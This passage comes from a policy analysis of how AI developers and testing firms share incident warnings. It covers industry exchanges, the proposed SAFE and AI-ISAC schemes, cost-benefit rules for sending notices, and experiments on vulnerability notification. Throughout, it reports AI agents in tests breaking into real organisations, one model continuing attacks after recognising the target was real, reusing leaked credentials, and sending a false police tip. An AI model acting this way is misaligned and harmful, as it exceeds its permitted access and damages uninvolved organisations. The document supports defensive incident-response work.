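The incidents at Irregular show how much the definitions matter. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, Irregular has since traced the separate disclosures to one test scenario, in which a model was supposed to help a disloyal employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company, but it matched a real internet domain. A model that breaks into a real business has probably shown a capability of concern. The invented name is harder to classify, because it was neither a flaw in a model nor an attempt to steal one. A lawyer who read the categories strictly might have left it out, even though it was the detail other developers most needed to check.

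In other respects the agreement should have been ideal for this case, because all four developers whose models went wrong in Irregular's tests belonged to the pilot. Anthropic could in principle have warned the other three on the day it found its incidents. The publicly known warnings came later and outside the agreement. Irregular messaged OpenAI five days after Anthropic found its incidents, and Anthropic published a post the following day.

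It is difficult to judge how well the agreement works in general. The Forum reports that information shared in the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and helped produce resources against misuse. It does not say how many warnings there were or how long they took, and it gives no example of a repair. The claim may well be true, but it comes from the organisation that runs the scheme, and outsiders cannot check it.

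Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, have no right to hear what its six members tell one another, and neither do testing companies or businesses with weak passwords. The Forum plans to admit other leading developers, explore sharing information with governments and distribute safety tools more widely. Outsiders might eventually benefit from a tool that members built after a warning, but the warning could be months old by then.

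### The proposed AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Its audience would be much wider than the Forum's, including hospitals and power companies that use AI or could be attacked with it.

The federal government's ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, published in October 2026, are separate from this centre. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented them as progress on a different recommendation in the plan, to add AI to the government's existing guidance on incident response. They include advice on sharing lessons but do not create a membership body.

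An AI-ISAC would also differ from the existing centres because AI is not really a sector. A hospital already belongs to the health sector's ISAC, or can join it, and may not want a second stream of alerts. An AI-ISAC would probably work better if it passed developers' warnings to the sector centres, which know what equipment their members use. The accountancy firm would still not receive the warnings unless it belonged to one of those centres.

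Experts seem to want something like this, with some reservations about value for money. In *AI Security Priorities*, information and incident sharing ranked second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff helped write that agenda before anyone knew about the fault in their own tests.

### Reporting a flaw to every developer it affects

An exchange among companies has limited use for an outside researcher who finds a flaw. With ordinary software, the researcher tells the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer prepares a patch, and they publish together on an agreed date. If several manufacturers' products have the same flaw, a coordination centre can bring the manufacturers together so that no one reveals it before the others are protected.

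In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI to handle flaws that affect several developers' models. The center would receive reports in a standard format and send them to the developers, hosting services, data suppliers and app makers that might need them. For a sensitive flaw, it would set a period for repairs before telling the public.

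Longpre and Appel recommend that reports state how often a bad output appears. This is important when one company warns another. Suppose a prompt defeats a model's safeguards in 3 per cent of attempts. A second developer that tries it twice on a model with the same failure rate has a 94 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and could wrongly dismiss the warning. It would need about 100 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure.

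FLARE-AI, an open-source system released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this idea into practice. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher might need a day or more to send the same flaw to a dozen organisations. FLARE-AI replaces their separate forms with one. The reporter has to fill in six fields and can add up to about 30, which appear only if relevant. The system then suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them.

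FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release. It could produce the report and the list of recipients, but it could deliver the report only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept it, so the reporter had to send the remaining copies. Anthropic and Google were among the companies consulted on the design, which is encouraging but does not mean they agreed to receive reports.

Recipients of a FLARE-AI report do not have to belong to an exchange or contribute anything in return. A small developer could therefore hear about an incident on the same day as a large one, provided that it accepted reports and the reporter realised it was exposed. The second condition would have been hard to meet in July. A report that Claude had broken into a company would probably have gone to Anthropic and perhaps to a public database. The reporter would have had to know that OpenAI, Meta and Google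 used the same test scenario in order to include them, and Irregular had the client list.

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that there is something to repair. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), points out that when an AI agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no catalogue number to publish. This objection applies less to Irregular's scenario, where engineers could change the name and disconnect the internet.

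### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a more ambitious proposal, a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had formed a week earlier to develop open tools for AI security. Contributors to the draft included people from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model.

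According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- got into or exploited another organisation's system without permission
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission

They would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used. An incident would count even if nobody meant it to happen, or if the people involved believed the target was simulated. That rule would clearly cover Irregular's tests, since Irregular had believed the company in its scenario did not exist. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a false tip sent through a police website, because anyone may use a public form.

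Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe the following timetable:

| Step | Deadline | Would a non-member hear? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | Only if the incident reached it |
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Only if it is a customer whose data may be exposed |
| Send a confidential report to SAFE | Four business days | No |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate | Yes, if it sees the report |
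| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | Only if the update is public |

These deadlines all apply to the company that had the incident. The two accounts give no deadline for SAFE to warn other members, although how quickly an exposed company heard about the incident would depend on that step. After receiving a report, SAFE would look for failures that several organisations shared and recommend ways to prevent them. It could also publish ready-made tests and rules for detecting an attack. One test might check whether a supposedly sealed environment can reach the internet. Any developer could run it, including one that had never joined SAFE, and SAFE would not have to reveal who had made the mistake.

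The timetable would have been no faster than what happened in the incidents at Irregular. If the deadline ran from Anthropic's discovery on Friday 24 July, the confidential report would have been due on Thursday 30 July. Anthropic published its account that day, and Irregular had messaged OpenAI the day before. SAFE would still have needed time to read the report and find out who else was exposed.

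The Medicare portal intrusion is a better case for the proposal. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, so a deadline of four business days would have ended on 18 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. A preliminary public report would have been due by 11 September, 13 days before the public learned of the intrusion. The promise to tell the affected organisation "as soon as possible" might not have changed much, because OpenAI could have argued that it needed to finish investigating.

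OpenAI would not have had to meet any of these deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive noted when the draft appeared that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members by then, including Amazon, Capital One, Cloudflare, Intel, Microsoft, Uber and Visa. Membership does not commit a company to SAFE's reporting rules. These were still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as a current request for comments.

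The absence of some developers from SAFE is a serious weakness. After OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face helped to draft SAFE. If the exchange had existed in July and Hugging Face had reported what it knew about its then-unknown attacker, other members could have checked their systems for the same signs. But OpenAI, the only company that could have recognised its own server name, would not have received the report. SAFE would need a way to contact non-members about a report, or at least members who would do so on its behalf.

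Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance, so they could receive a warning through either group, but they might not be allowed to pass it on. The Forum's agreement limits what recipients may do with shared information, and confidential exchanges usually have their own rules.

An essay in CircleID accepts the comparison with aviation but objects that SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA, a public host with nothing to sell. SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings. That would help, but several of the companies behind the draft also sell security products or AI infrastructure, so they may have an interest in which safeguards SAFE recommends. A small developer might reasonably hesitate to report its failures to a body that includes many of its suppliers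 and competitors.

The draft also offers no formal safe harbour, so a company that reported an incident would risk others using the report against it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That enthusiasm may not last once companies have something embarrassing to report. AIS had 304 participants at its peak and lost half of them within a year.

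### What outsiders hear

A company that belongs to none of these arrangements usually learns of an incident only when it becomes public. Manifold Security, which sells AI security services, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. The count excludes undisclosed incidents, some of which have presumably been secret for longer.

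Those 70 days include the time a developer takes to notice that something happened, but SAFE's 30-day deadline would presumably start only afterwards, so it would not simply cut the wait to 30 days. Philadelphia's police department, for example, could not have read about Anthropic's false tip within 30 days of receiving it, because Anthropic took 72 days to find it.

Published accounts often leave out what another company would need to check its own exposure. Manifold found that only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12 per cent with the exact model and version. A company that uses an older version of the same model would then have to guess whether the incident concerned it. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that developers may often need to contact users before going public. Such contact would help deployers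 and other customers, but not a company whose only connection to the incident is a similar weakness.

OpenAI's current practice has the same gap. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said on 15 October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident it has identified an incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He did not commit to a deadline and said governments should set their own. For incidents found in its review of past tests, OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named. If the organisation is not named, OpenAI publishes a general account of what it found and did. Another health agency with a portal like Australia's would have to work out from that account that its own portal has the same weakness.

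## Choosing whom to tell, what to say and when

A company that wants to warn others after an incident rarely has a list of whom to tell. It can build one by working out what made the incident possible and who else shares that factor. The factor could be a model, a software component, a supplier, a testing contractor, a set of credentials or a weakness in the target.

### Tracing a shared exposure

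One incident can create a need to warn several groups. The invented company name and the open internet connection in Irregular's tests could have caused problems for any of its clients. In the most serious break-in that Anthropic reported, Claude Opus 4.7 also kept attacking in all four test runs after recognising that the company was real. Businesses that use Opus 4.7 for security work are exposed to that behaviour even if they have never heard of Irregular, so they need a different warning.

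Software components are probably the easiest link to trace, because many companies keep inventories of them. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* describes flaws in AI tools from three developers, including NVIDIA and Salesforce. The security company Palo Alto Networks traced the flaws to how all three tools used the same outside library. The developers learned of the flaws in April 2025 and had fixed their tools by the end of July.

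A sender does not have to find every user if someone else has the customer list. OpenAI warned JFrog about flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. JFrog then fixed its cloud service, which protected cloud customers automatically, and told customers who ran the software themselves to upgrade. By 31 July the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, had issued an advisory that security software can read, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). The advisory probably reached many organisations that OpenAI could not have named.

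A testing contractor usually has to trace its own clients, and Irregular seems to have done so at least in part. It said in September that it had told the relevant developers, including Google, in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). If so, Google heard roughly seven weeks before the public did. But Irregular may have counted as relevant only the developers whose models had broken into something, and a client whose models had never used the open connection would still have wanted to know about it. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

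Credentials can connect organisations that have no business relationship. OpenAI says that during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, one of its models reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The token worked on GitHub, so GitHub needed to know, as did both developers. The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* reports that the credentials OpenAI's agents used on other services around the time of the Hugging Face breach were also in public view. The service where a credential works can often identify the account's owner when the developer cannot.

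To reach organisations that share only a weakness, the sender has to rely on sector exchanges and national cybersecurity agencies.

Cybersecurity teams have dealt with similar problems for years. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, divides the companies connected to a software flaw into three groups. Upstream vendors supply a component, downstream vendors build it into their products, and peer vendors make comparable products or use the same component.

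Peers with similar products are easy to overlook. Someone discovered a flaw called httpoxy in web software in 2001, and others rediscovered it several times, but nobody investigated how it affected similar products until an exploit turned up in 2016. That wider search led to 14 separate entries in the public catalogue of flaws.

FIRST recommends that companies record which outside components they use, get to know their peers and arrange contacts before anything goes wrong. It also suggests using a coordinator when many companies are affected. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that direct messages between companies work less well as more companies are involved. The number of pairs that may need to communicate rises from six with four companies to 190 with 20.

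### Deciding whether to send a notice

Tracing may produce a long list of organisations that are only slightly likely to be exposed. A simple rule is to notify an organisation when

q × d × L > r + s

The left side is the expected benefit, where q is the chance that the recipient shares the flaw, d is how much a notice would reduce the probability of harm if it does, and L is the loss that the harm would cause. The right side is the total cost, where r is what the recipient spends on checking and s is what disclosure is expected to cost the sender, for example in lost business or lawsuits.

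The table uses invented figures for a developer deciding whether to warn another client of its testing contractor. L is $5 million and r is $20,000 throughout. A redacted notice reduces s by leaving out details that would embarrass the sender or identify a victim.

| Notice | q | d | s | Benefit | Total cost | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.2 | 0.3 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
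| Full | 0.02 | 0.3 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Redacted | 0.02 | 0.3 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Redacted, less useful | 0.02 | 0.2 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | No |

With these figures, a full notice is worthwhile if the chance of a shared flaw is above 8 per cent, and a redacted one if it is above about 1.7 per cent. But redaction only helps if the notice remains useful. In the last row, the sender has removed so much that the recipient is less able to protect itself, and the notice fails the test again.

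Irregular's invented company name is a good example of a detail to leave out, because publishing it would identify the real business that Claude broke into. To protect that business, a sender could instead ask recipients to check whether any invented names in their own tests matched real websites. That request would be just as useful to recipients.

The rule can be too strict if the sender applies it to one recipient at a time. If 50 organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of having the flaw, a full notice to any one of them fails the test. But if disclosure costs the sender $100,000 however many it tells, a notice to all 50 has a benefit of $1.5 million and a total cost of $1.1 million. It is doubtful that the cost is fixed, because a message to 50 organisations is more likely to leak, but much of the legal and technical preparation only needs doing once.

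Senders will have to guess most of the figures, but they can still separate likely recipients from unlikely ones. Zhu and colleagues write that an attack on one AI system will probably work on another. For a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, q is therefore high for most other developers. q was also high for Irregular's other clients once Anthropic had found the open connection.

The larger problem is that the sender pays s and gets none of the benefit. In the first row, the notice yields an overall gain of $180,000, but the sender loses $100,000. If the sender considers only its own finances, it will say nothing, even if it is certain the recipient has the flaw. The recipient would be $280,000 better off after paying for the check, so it could afford to compensate the sender, but it cannot offer to pay for a warning it does not know exists.

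FIRST lists perceived competitive advantage among the reasons companies withhold information from peers. A developer might gain customers if a rival had an incident. It may still warn others to avoid being sued for silence, protect its reputation or receive warnings in return, but in this example those benefits would have to be worth at least $100,000 to the developer. Without a legal duty, senders will therefore tend to tell too few organisations.

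An organisation can also warn too many others, because the recipients pay for the checks. A cautious legal department might send a vague message to thousands of companies to prove that it had warned everyone. If each company had a 0.1 per cent chance of sharing the flaw, the expected benefit of checking would be at most $1,500 per company, but the check would cost $20,000. Most companies would sensibly ignore the message, and they might ignore the next warning too.

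### What a notice should contain

The recipient of a notice needs to work out quickly whether it is exposed and what to do about it. The table shows a notice that Irregular could have sent to its other clients on 27 July 2026, the day Anthropic told it about the break-ins. The wording is invented, but the facts come from Anthropic's later account.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Known facts and their certainty | Confirmed: a client's models reached the internet from our test environment and broke into three organisations. Not yet known: whether other clients' models did the same. |
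| Shared exposure | You have run tests in this environment since April. |
| Action requested | Pause these tests. Search your records for connections to outside systems, and check whether invented company names match real websites. |
| Who is already acting | We are investigating the open connection. The client is contacting the three organisations. |
| Limits on onward sharing | Share this only with staff who need it for the check and with any organisation your models reached. |
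| Contact | A named engineer and a deputy, by phone and email. |
| Next update | 29 July, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The request has to suit the recipient. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that users replace their access tokens, review recent activity on their accounts and email the company's security team with any concerns. This advice suited customers worried about stolen data better than OpenAI.

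Precise details make checking faster. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), about a later Artifactory flaw, lists the vulnerable versions, so an administrator can check the installed version against the list in minutes. AI developers could similarly give the model version, the test dates and the name of the environment.

A sender that cannot yet explain a flaw can still ask recipients to upgrade or disconnect something, since recipients sometimes benefit from an action without knowing the reason for it. A June 2015 update to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained a fix that nobody recognised as a security fix until May 2016. FIRST notes that companies which installed the whole update were protected 11 months before those which picked out only the known security fixes.

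FIRST also advises recipients to acknowledge every message, and advises everyone not to rely on a single point of contact. Emails can go unread, as OpenAI's to Services Australia did, so a sender that has heard nothing after a few hours should try another route.

### Sending a notice in stages

A sender can issue a short warning before it understands everything, then add details as it confirms them. FIRST describes an early notice that names the product, the worst likely effect and where further information will appear, but leaves out anything that would help an attacker. In April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL project announced that fixes for several serious flaws would arrive in five days. Users could find their affected systems and assign staff before the details came out.

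OpenAI was more cautious about Artifactory. Its first statement on the Hugging Face breach mentioned only a flaw in third-party software and said OpenAI had told the maker. OpenAI named Artifactory a week later, after JFrog had fixed the flaw (Fortune, 2026). Naming it earlier would have let other users restrict access to the software, but it would also have told attackers where to look for an unfixed flaw. Even publishing a fix can reveal that a competitor's product has the same flaw, which is a good reason to warn peers first.

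There is less reason to withhold the details of a badly configured test environment. If a contractor left a connection open, its other clients can close theirs as soon as they are told, and an outsider can do little with the information. The victims' identities usually do need protecting. On 30 July Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one incident within a week, but held back the others to protect the organisations concerned.

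Early notices will sometimes be wrong. If the sender in the first row of the earlier table is only 50 per cent sure that the fault exists, the expected benefit falls from $300,000 to $150,000, which still exceeds the $120,000 cost. If the sender waits a week to be certain, the notice might arrive after much of the harm has occurred. If d falls to 0.1 as a result, the benefit is only $100,000, which is less than the cost. Speed matters less if the danger will last for months, or if a mistaken warning would make recipients shut down something important.

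Corrections are easier to follow when they are dated. The companies revised their accounts of the Hugging Face breach several times. Dubach argues that these revisions were not a failure of reporting, but that changing the claims silently would have been. The Canadian advisory's updates are numbered, so readers can see what is new. The sender of a private notice should also send each correction to everyone who received the original, since some may still be acting on it.

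### What contracts can require or block

Companies can agree in advance who will warn whom. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents called for contracts with notification clauses, audit rights, commitments on evidence and clear communication channels. They also discussed how the way an organisation buys AI may limit what it can find out during an incident. A hospital that uses a model through a reseller, for example, may not appear on the developer's customer list.

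A contract can set a deadline for notice even when no statute does. The UK's AI Security Institute detected the incidents in its tests on 28 July and contained them within about an hour, but told OpenAI only on 3 August. Under a 24-hour clause, OpenAI would have heard five days earlier, probably in less detail. OpenAI has since said it will set up clearer notification and escalation processes for outside tests.

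A contract clause would need to cover any fault the contractor finds in one client's tests that could affect another's. A clause limited to incidents in a client's own tests would not have helped Irregular's other clients. Each client would have to accept that its own incidents might lead to warnings for competitors, but in return it would receive warnings from their incidents, a benefit that a sender acting alone does not get.

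A confidentiality clause covering test results may prevent a contractor from telling one client what went wrong for another. The contractor Irregular evidently had some freedom to share such information, because OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents involving other developers. It is unclear whether Irregular first needed those developers' permission.

An exception could let the contractor describe a fault, and the check it calls for, to any client that might have the same fault, without naming the client where it appeared. There are so few leading developers that recipients might guess the name anyway. The exception would therefore probably protect the details of clients' tests better than their identities.

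## When a notice prevents duplicated and omitted responses

After an AI incident, each exposed organisation has to do some work itself, while other work needs doing only once. If ten developers use a faulty software component, each has to replace its own copy, but only one needs to find out why the component fails or persuade its supplier to fix it. Notifying more organisations generally leads to more repairs, but it can also lead several of them to duplicate the work that needs doing only once, or all of them to leave it to someone else.

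Sometimes a few organisations can do work that would otherwise fall to many. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured how many computers running AI models with a program called Ollama were open to the internet. Each operator could close off its own machine, but the machines change addresses so quickly that one round of warnings would soon be out of date. The paper recommends that the program's developers build better access controls into their guidance, and that hosting companies look for exposed machines and warn the customers running them. Ten hosting companies account for about 47 per cent of the weighted observations.

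### Repairs that every organisation must make

Suppose one of ten developers finds a flaw that all ten share, and each of the other nine has a 30 per cent chance of finding it alone. If the finder says nothing, on average 2.7 of the nine will repeat its investigation and 6.3 will stay exposed. If it tells all nine and 80 per cent of them act, 7.2 will run a short check and repair the flaw, and 1.8 will stay exposed.

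The notice protects 4.5 more developers. It also reduces their total work if a check takes less than three-eighths as long as an investigation, because 7.2 checks then take less time than 2.7 investigations. Checking a test environment for an open internet connection might take an hour, while discovering the connection from strange behaviour in the records could take weeks.

This calculation assumes that the notice is correct, that every developer who finds the flaw repairs it, and that those who ignore the notice never find the flaw themselves. The last assumption is probably too pessimistic. The table varies both this assumption and the 80 per cent figure.

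| Share that acts on the notice | Still exposed if the others never find the flaw | Still exposed if the others keep their 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| No notice | 6.3 | 6.3 |

In the middle column, sending a notice is worse than sending none if fewer than 30 per cent of recipients act on it. This could happen if the notice stopped people looking, for example because a manager read it and assumed the security team had dealt with the problem. If recipients keep looking as before, a notice does some good even if most of them ignore it.

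The averages also don't show how much the developers' chances of finding the flaw depend on each other. If the nine search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 4 per cent. If they all use the same testing tool, they might all find it or all miss it, and the chance that all miss it is 70 per cent. In both cases, an average of 6.3 developers miss the flaw. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they hire some of the same contractors. A notice is most useful when the other developers would have missed the flaw for the same reason.

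### Jobs that one organisation can do for all

Now suppose somebody has to persuade the supplier to fix the component. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses situations in which one volunteer can provide something for a whole group, but each member would rather someone else did it. Suppose each developer gains b if the supplier fixes the component, and any developer that does the work loses c, which is less than b. The developers all decide at the same time whether to do it, without consulting each other.

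A developer that acts gets b − c for certain. One that holds back gets b if anybody else acts, and nothing if nobody does. If each of N developers holds back with probability x, the chance that the other N − 1 all hold back is x^(N−1). Holding back is therefore worth b(1 − x^(N−1)) on average. Developers will only be willing to choose at random if both options are equally good:

b − c = b(1 − x^(N−1)), so x^(N−1) = c/b

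The chance that nobody acts is x^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results if the work costs a fifth of what each developer gains from it.

| Developers that know | Chance that each acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 51% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% | 32% | 48% |

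Telling ten developers instead of two raises the chance that none responds from 4 to about 17 per cent. At least two of the ten still do the same job about half the time. Exactly one developer acts in only about a third of cases, however many of them know.

Real companies may do better than the model predicts. It assumes that they are identical and cannot talk to each other, and experiments have not generally confirmed that larger groups fail more often. If volunteers can share the cost, a larger group may even be more likely to act. In later work on unequal players, Diekmann found that adding players does not always make action less likely. The same mathematics implied that the players with the lowest costs or the most to gain were the most likely to hold back, but Diekmann doubted that real people behave this way. In Irregular's case, most people would expect the contractor to repair its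 own test environment, because it could do so most easily.

The general problem still appears in AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025) summarises a meeting of 36 experts, who said that responsibility spreads across so many companies that none is clearly accountable. Contracts often stop the companies from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say that a problem began elsewhere.

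One remedy is to make the consequences of inaction clearer. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that people become more likely to volunteer when failure would do more damage. With ten developers, lowering c/b from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the chance that nobody acts from 17 to 8 per cent. A notice could lower c/b by explaining that a flaw is more serious than the recipients had thought. An offer to pay part of the volunteer's costs could also lower it.

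It is simpler to name who will act. If a notice tells ten developers that developer C will contact the supplier by Thursday, the other nine can get on with their own repairs. If the nine rely entirely on C, naming it reduces the risk of omission as long as C is more than 83 per cent reliable. Naming a deputy to step in if C has not confirmed by the deadline makes omission much less likely. If C and the deputy are each 90 per cent reliable and their failures are independent, the chance that neither acts is 1 per cent. When a notice names no one, sending it to more organisations can make it more likely that none of them responds.

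### Experiments on warning system owners

Cybersecurity researchers have tested notices by warning some owners of vulnerable systems before others. In April 2014 the OpenSSL project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that could reveal a server's secret keys. Three weeks later, researchers scanned the internet and found about 589,000 systems that still had the flaw. They excluded devices that administrators probably could not repair and matched the rest to 4,648 contact addresses.

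The researchers randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May, so the second group served as a control until then. Each email listed the vulnerable systems and linked to a repair guide.

| Time after the first emails | Notified contacts that had begun repairs | Contacts not yet notified that had begun repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
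| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the notices had raised the share of contacts taking action by almost 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 47 per cent. Once the second group had received its emails, the share reached about 57 per cent in both groups. These figures count a contact once it had repaired one system, even if it left hundreds of others vulnerable, so they overstate how many repairs owners had completed.

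The emails made a difference even though Heartbleed was already world news. Seventeen recipients answered a survey, and all of them had known about the flaw and begun repairs before the email arrived. They most often explained that some systems remained unrepaired because they did not control them or their scans had missed them. The emails helped by showing them which machines to repair. Similarly, an AI company that has read about an incident in the press may not know that one of its products uses the model concerned.

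An organisation's silence was also a poor guide to whether it had acted. More than three-quarters of contacts never replied to the emails, but 59 per cent of those had repaired something within three weeks. A sender that wants to know whether a recipient is still exposed may therefore need to check another way.

In 2016 researchers ran a larger experiment with three problems: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that left one type of connection open, and servers that attackers could use to flood a target with traffic. They randomly assigned contacts to groups and varied whom they wrote to and how much they explained. For the industrial systems and traffic-flooding servers, about a quarter of contacts received no notice until the study ended. The firewall comparison was weaker because the researchers had to warn all the owners before another study was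 published, so they used repair rates from the preceding weeks as a control.

Direct emails with detailed instructions worked best. After two weeks, contacts who received them were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have begun repairs on firewalls, and three times as likely on industrial systems. But even in the best groups at most 18 per cent had acted, and most contacts that acted repaired only some of their machines. The notices had no significant effect on the servers used for flooding. Their owners had already seen a great deal of publicity and several earlier campaigns, so those who still hadn't made repairs were probably the hardest to persuade.

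The experiment also tested sending warnings through central bodies. The researchers asked US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, to pass warnings to its counterparts abroad. Contacts in this group did no better than the control group, and one national team said it had received nothing from US-CERT. Direct warnings to national teams worked somewhat better, but those teams varied greatly. A warning can therefore easily get lost when it passes through a central body.

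A month later, the researchers sent a reminder to a random half of the contacts that had received the detailed emails but not acted. It made no noticeable difference, so the recipients had probably not just forgotten. Either the emails were going to the wrong people, or the recipients had decided against the repair or could not make it.

### Later trials and the importance of the recipient

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed ten notification campaigns from 2014 to 2024. Heartbleed aside, repair rates after researchers emailed strangers were typically between about 2 and 30 per cent. This range is only a rough guide to what to expect, because the campaigns covered different flaws and measured repairs differently, and many repairs would have happened anyway.

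*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes a controlled trial of warnings about misleading files that attackers had placed on other people's websites. The researchers sent up to three warnings, ten days apart. The removal rate was 29.6 per cent in the notified group and 6.1 per cent in the control group. However, removing a file does not necessarily fix the vulnerability that let an attacker upload it.

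Delivering the notice is often the main obstacle. In one campaign, researchers sent 35,832 reports about website flaws, but only 2,064 (5.8 per cent) got through. Owners who read a report had about a 40 per cent chance of fixing the flaw. The few leading AI developers should be much easier to reach, but owners of websites with weak passwords are more like the recipients in this campaign.

Recipients also seem to respond better to an organisation they already deal with. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied an internet provider that restricted some customers' connections until they repaired a vulnerable device. According to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 87 per cent of these customers made the repair, compared with 75 per cent of those who received only an email. The restriction helped, but the emails alone did far better than researchers' emails usually do, probably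 because customers recognised their provider and knew that it could cut them off.

Google's records of hijacked websites in 2014 and 2015 also suggest that contacting owners directly helps. Owners whom Google could contact directly cleaned up their sites in over 75 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when Google only put a warning in its search results. Some of this difference may arise because more careful owners give Google their contact details. Attackers hijacked more than 12 per cent of the cleaned-up sites again within 30 days, and many owners had not repaired the original weakness.

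The most informative trial for AI incidents may be one about online advertising, because several companies had to cooperate on the solution. Disreputable websites can pass off their advertising space as belonging to a reputable site by using the same seller number. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) studied about 2,900 organisations affected by this practice. The researchers contacted websites first, then the networks that sell the space, and finally advertisers. In each round, a randomly chosen third received no notice.

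Vekaria and colleagues found that the networks made the most difference, although they had expected advertisers to have the most influence, because advertisers pay for the space and suffer if their brands appear on disreputable sites. Of the networks notified, 81.6 per cent reduced the problem on their own systems, a figure that counts any reduction, however small. The networks issue many of the seller numbers and can change who uses them. After an AI incident, asking a testing contractor or cloud host to act may similarly be more effective than warning the organisation that would suffer most.

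### Warnings to AI companies

There is less evidence on AI companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw that lets an eavesdropper learn about a conversation with a language model from indirect signs in its traffic. In June 2025 the researchers told 28 language model providers about it. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

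If only those four providers acted, the share would be 14 per cent, far below the 80 per cent in the ten-developer example. The true share may be higher, and some providers may have reasonably judged the risk small. A notice that a model has broken into a real company would presumably get more attention. But even the fastest repairs took about two months, so a sender cannot count on a leading developer to respond within days.

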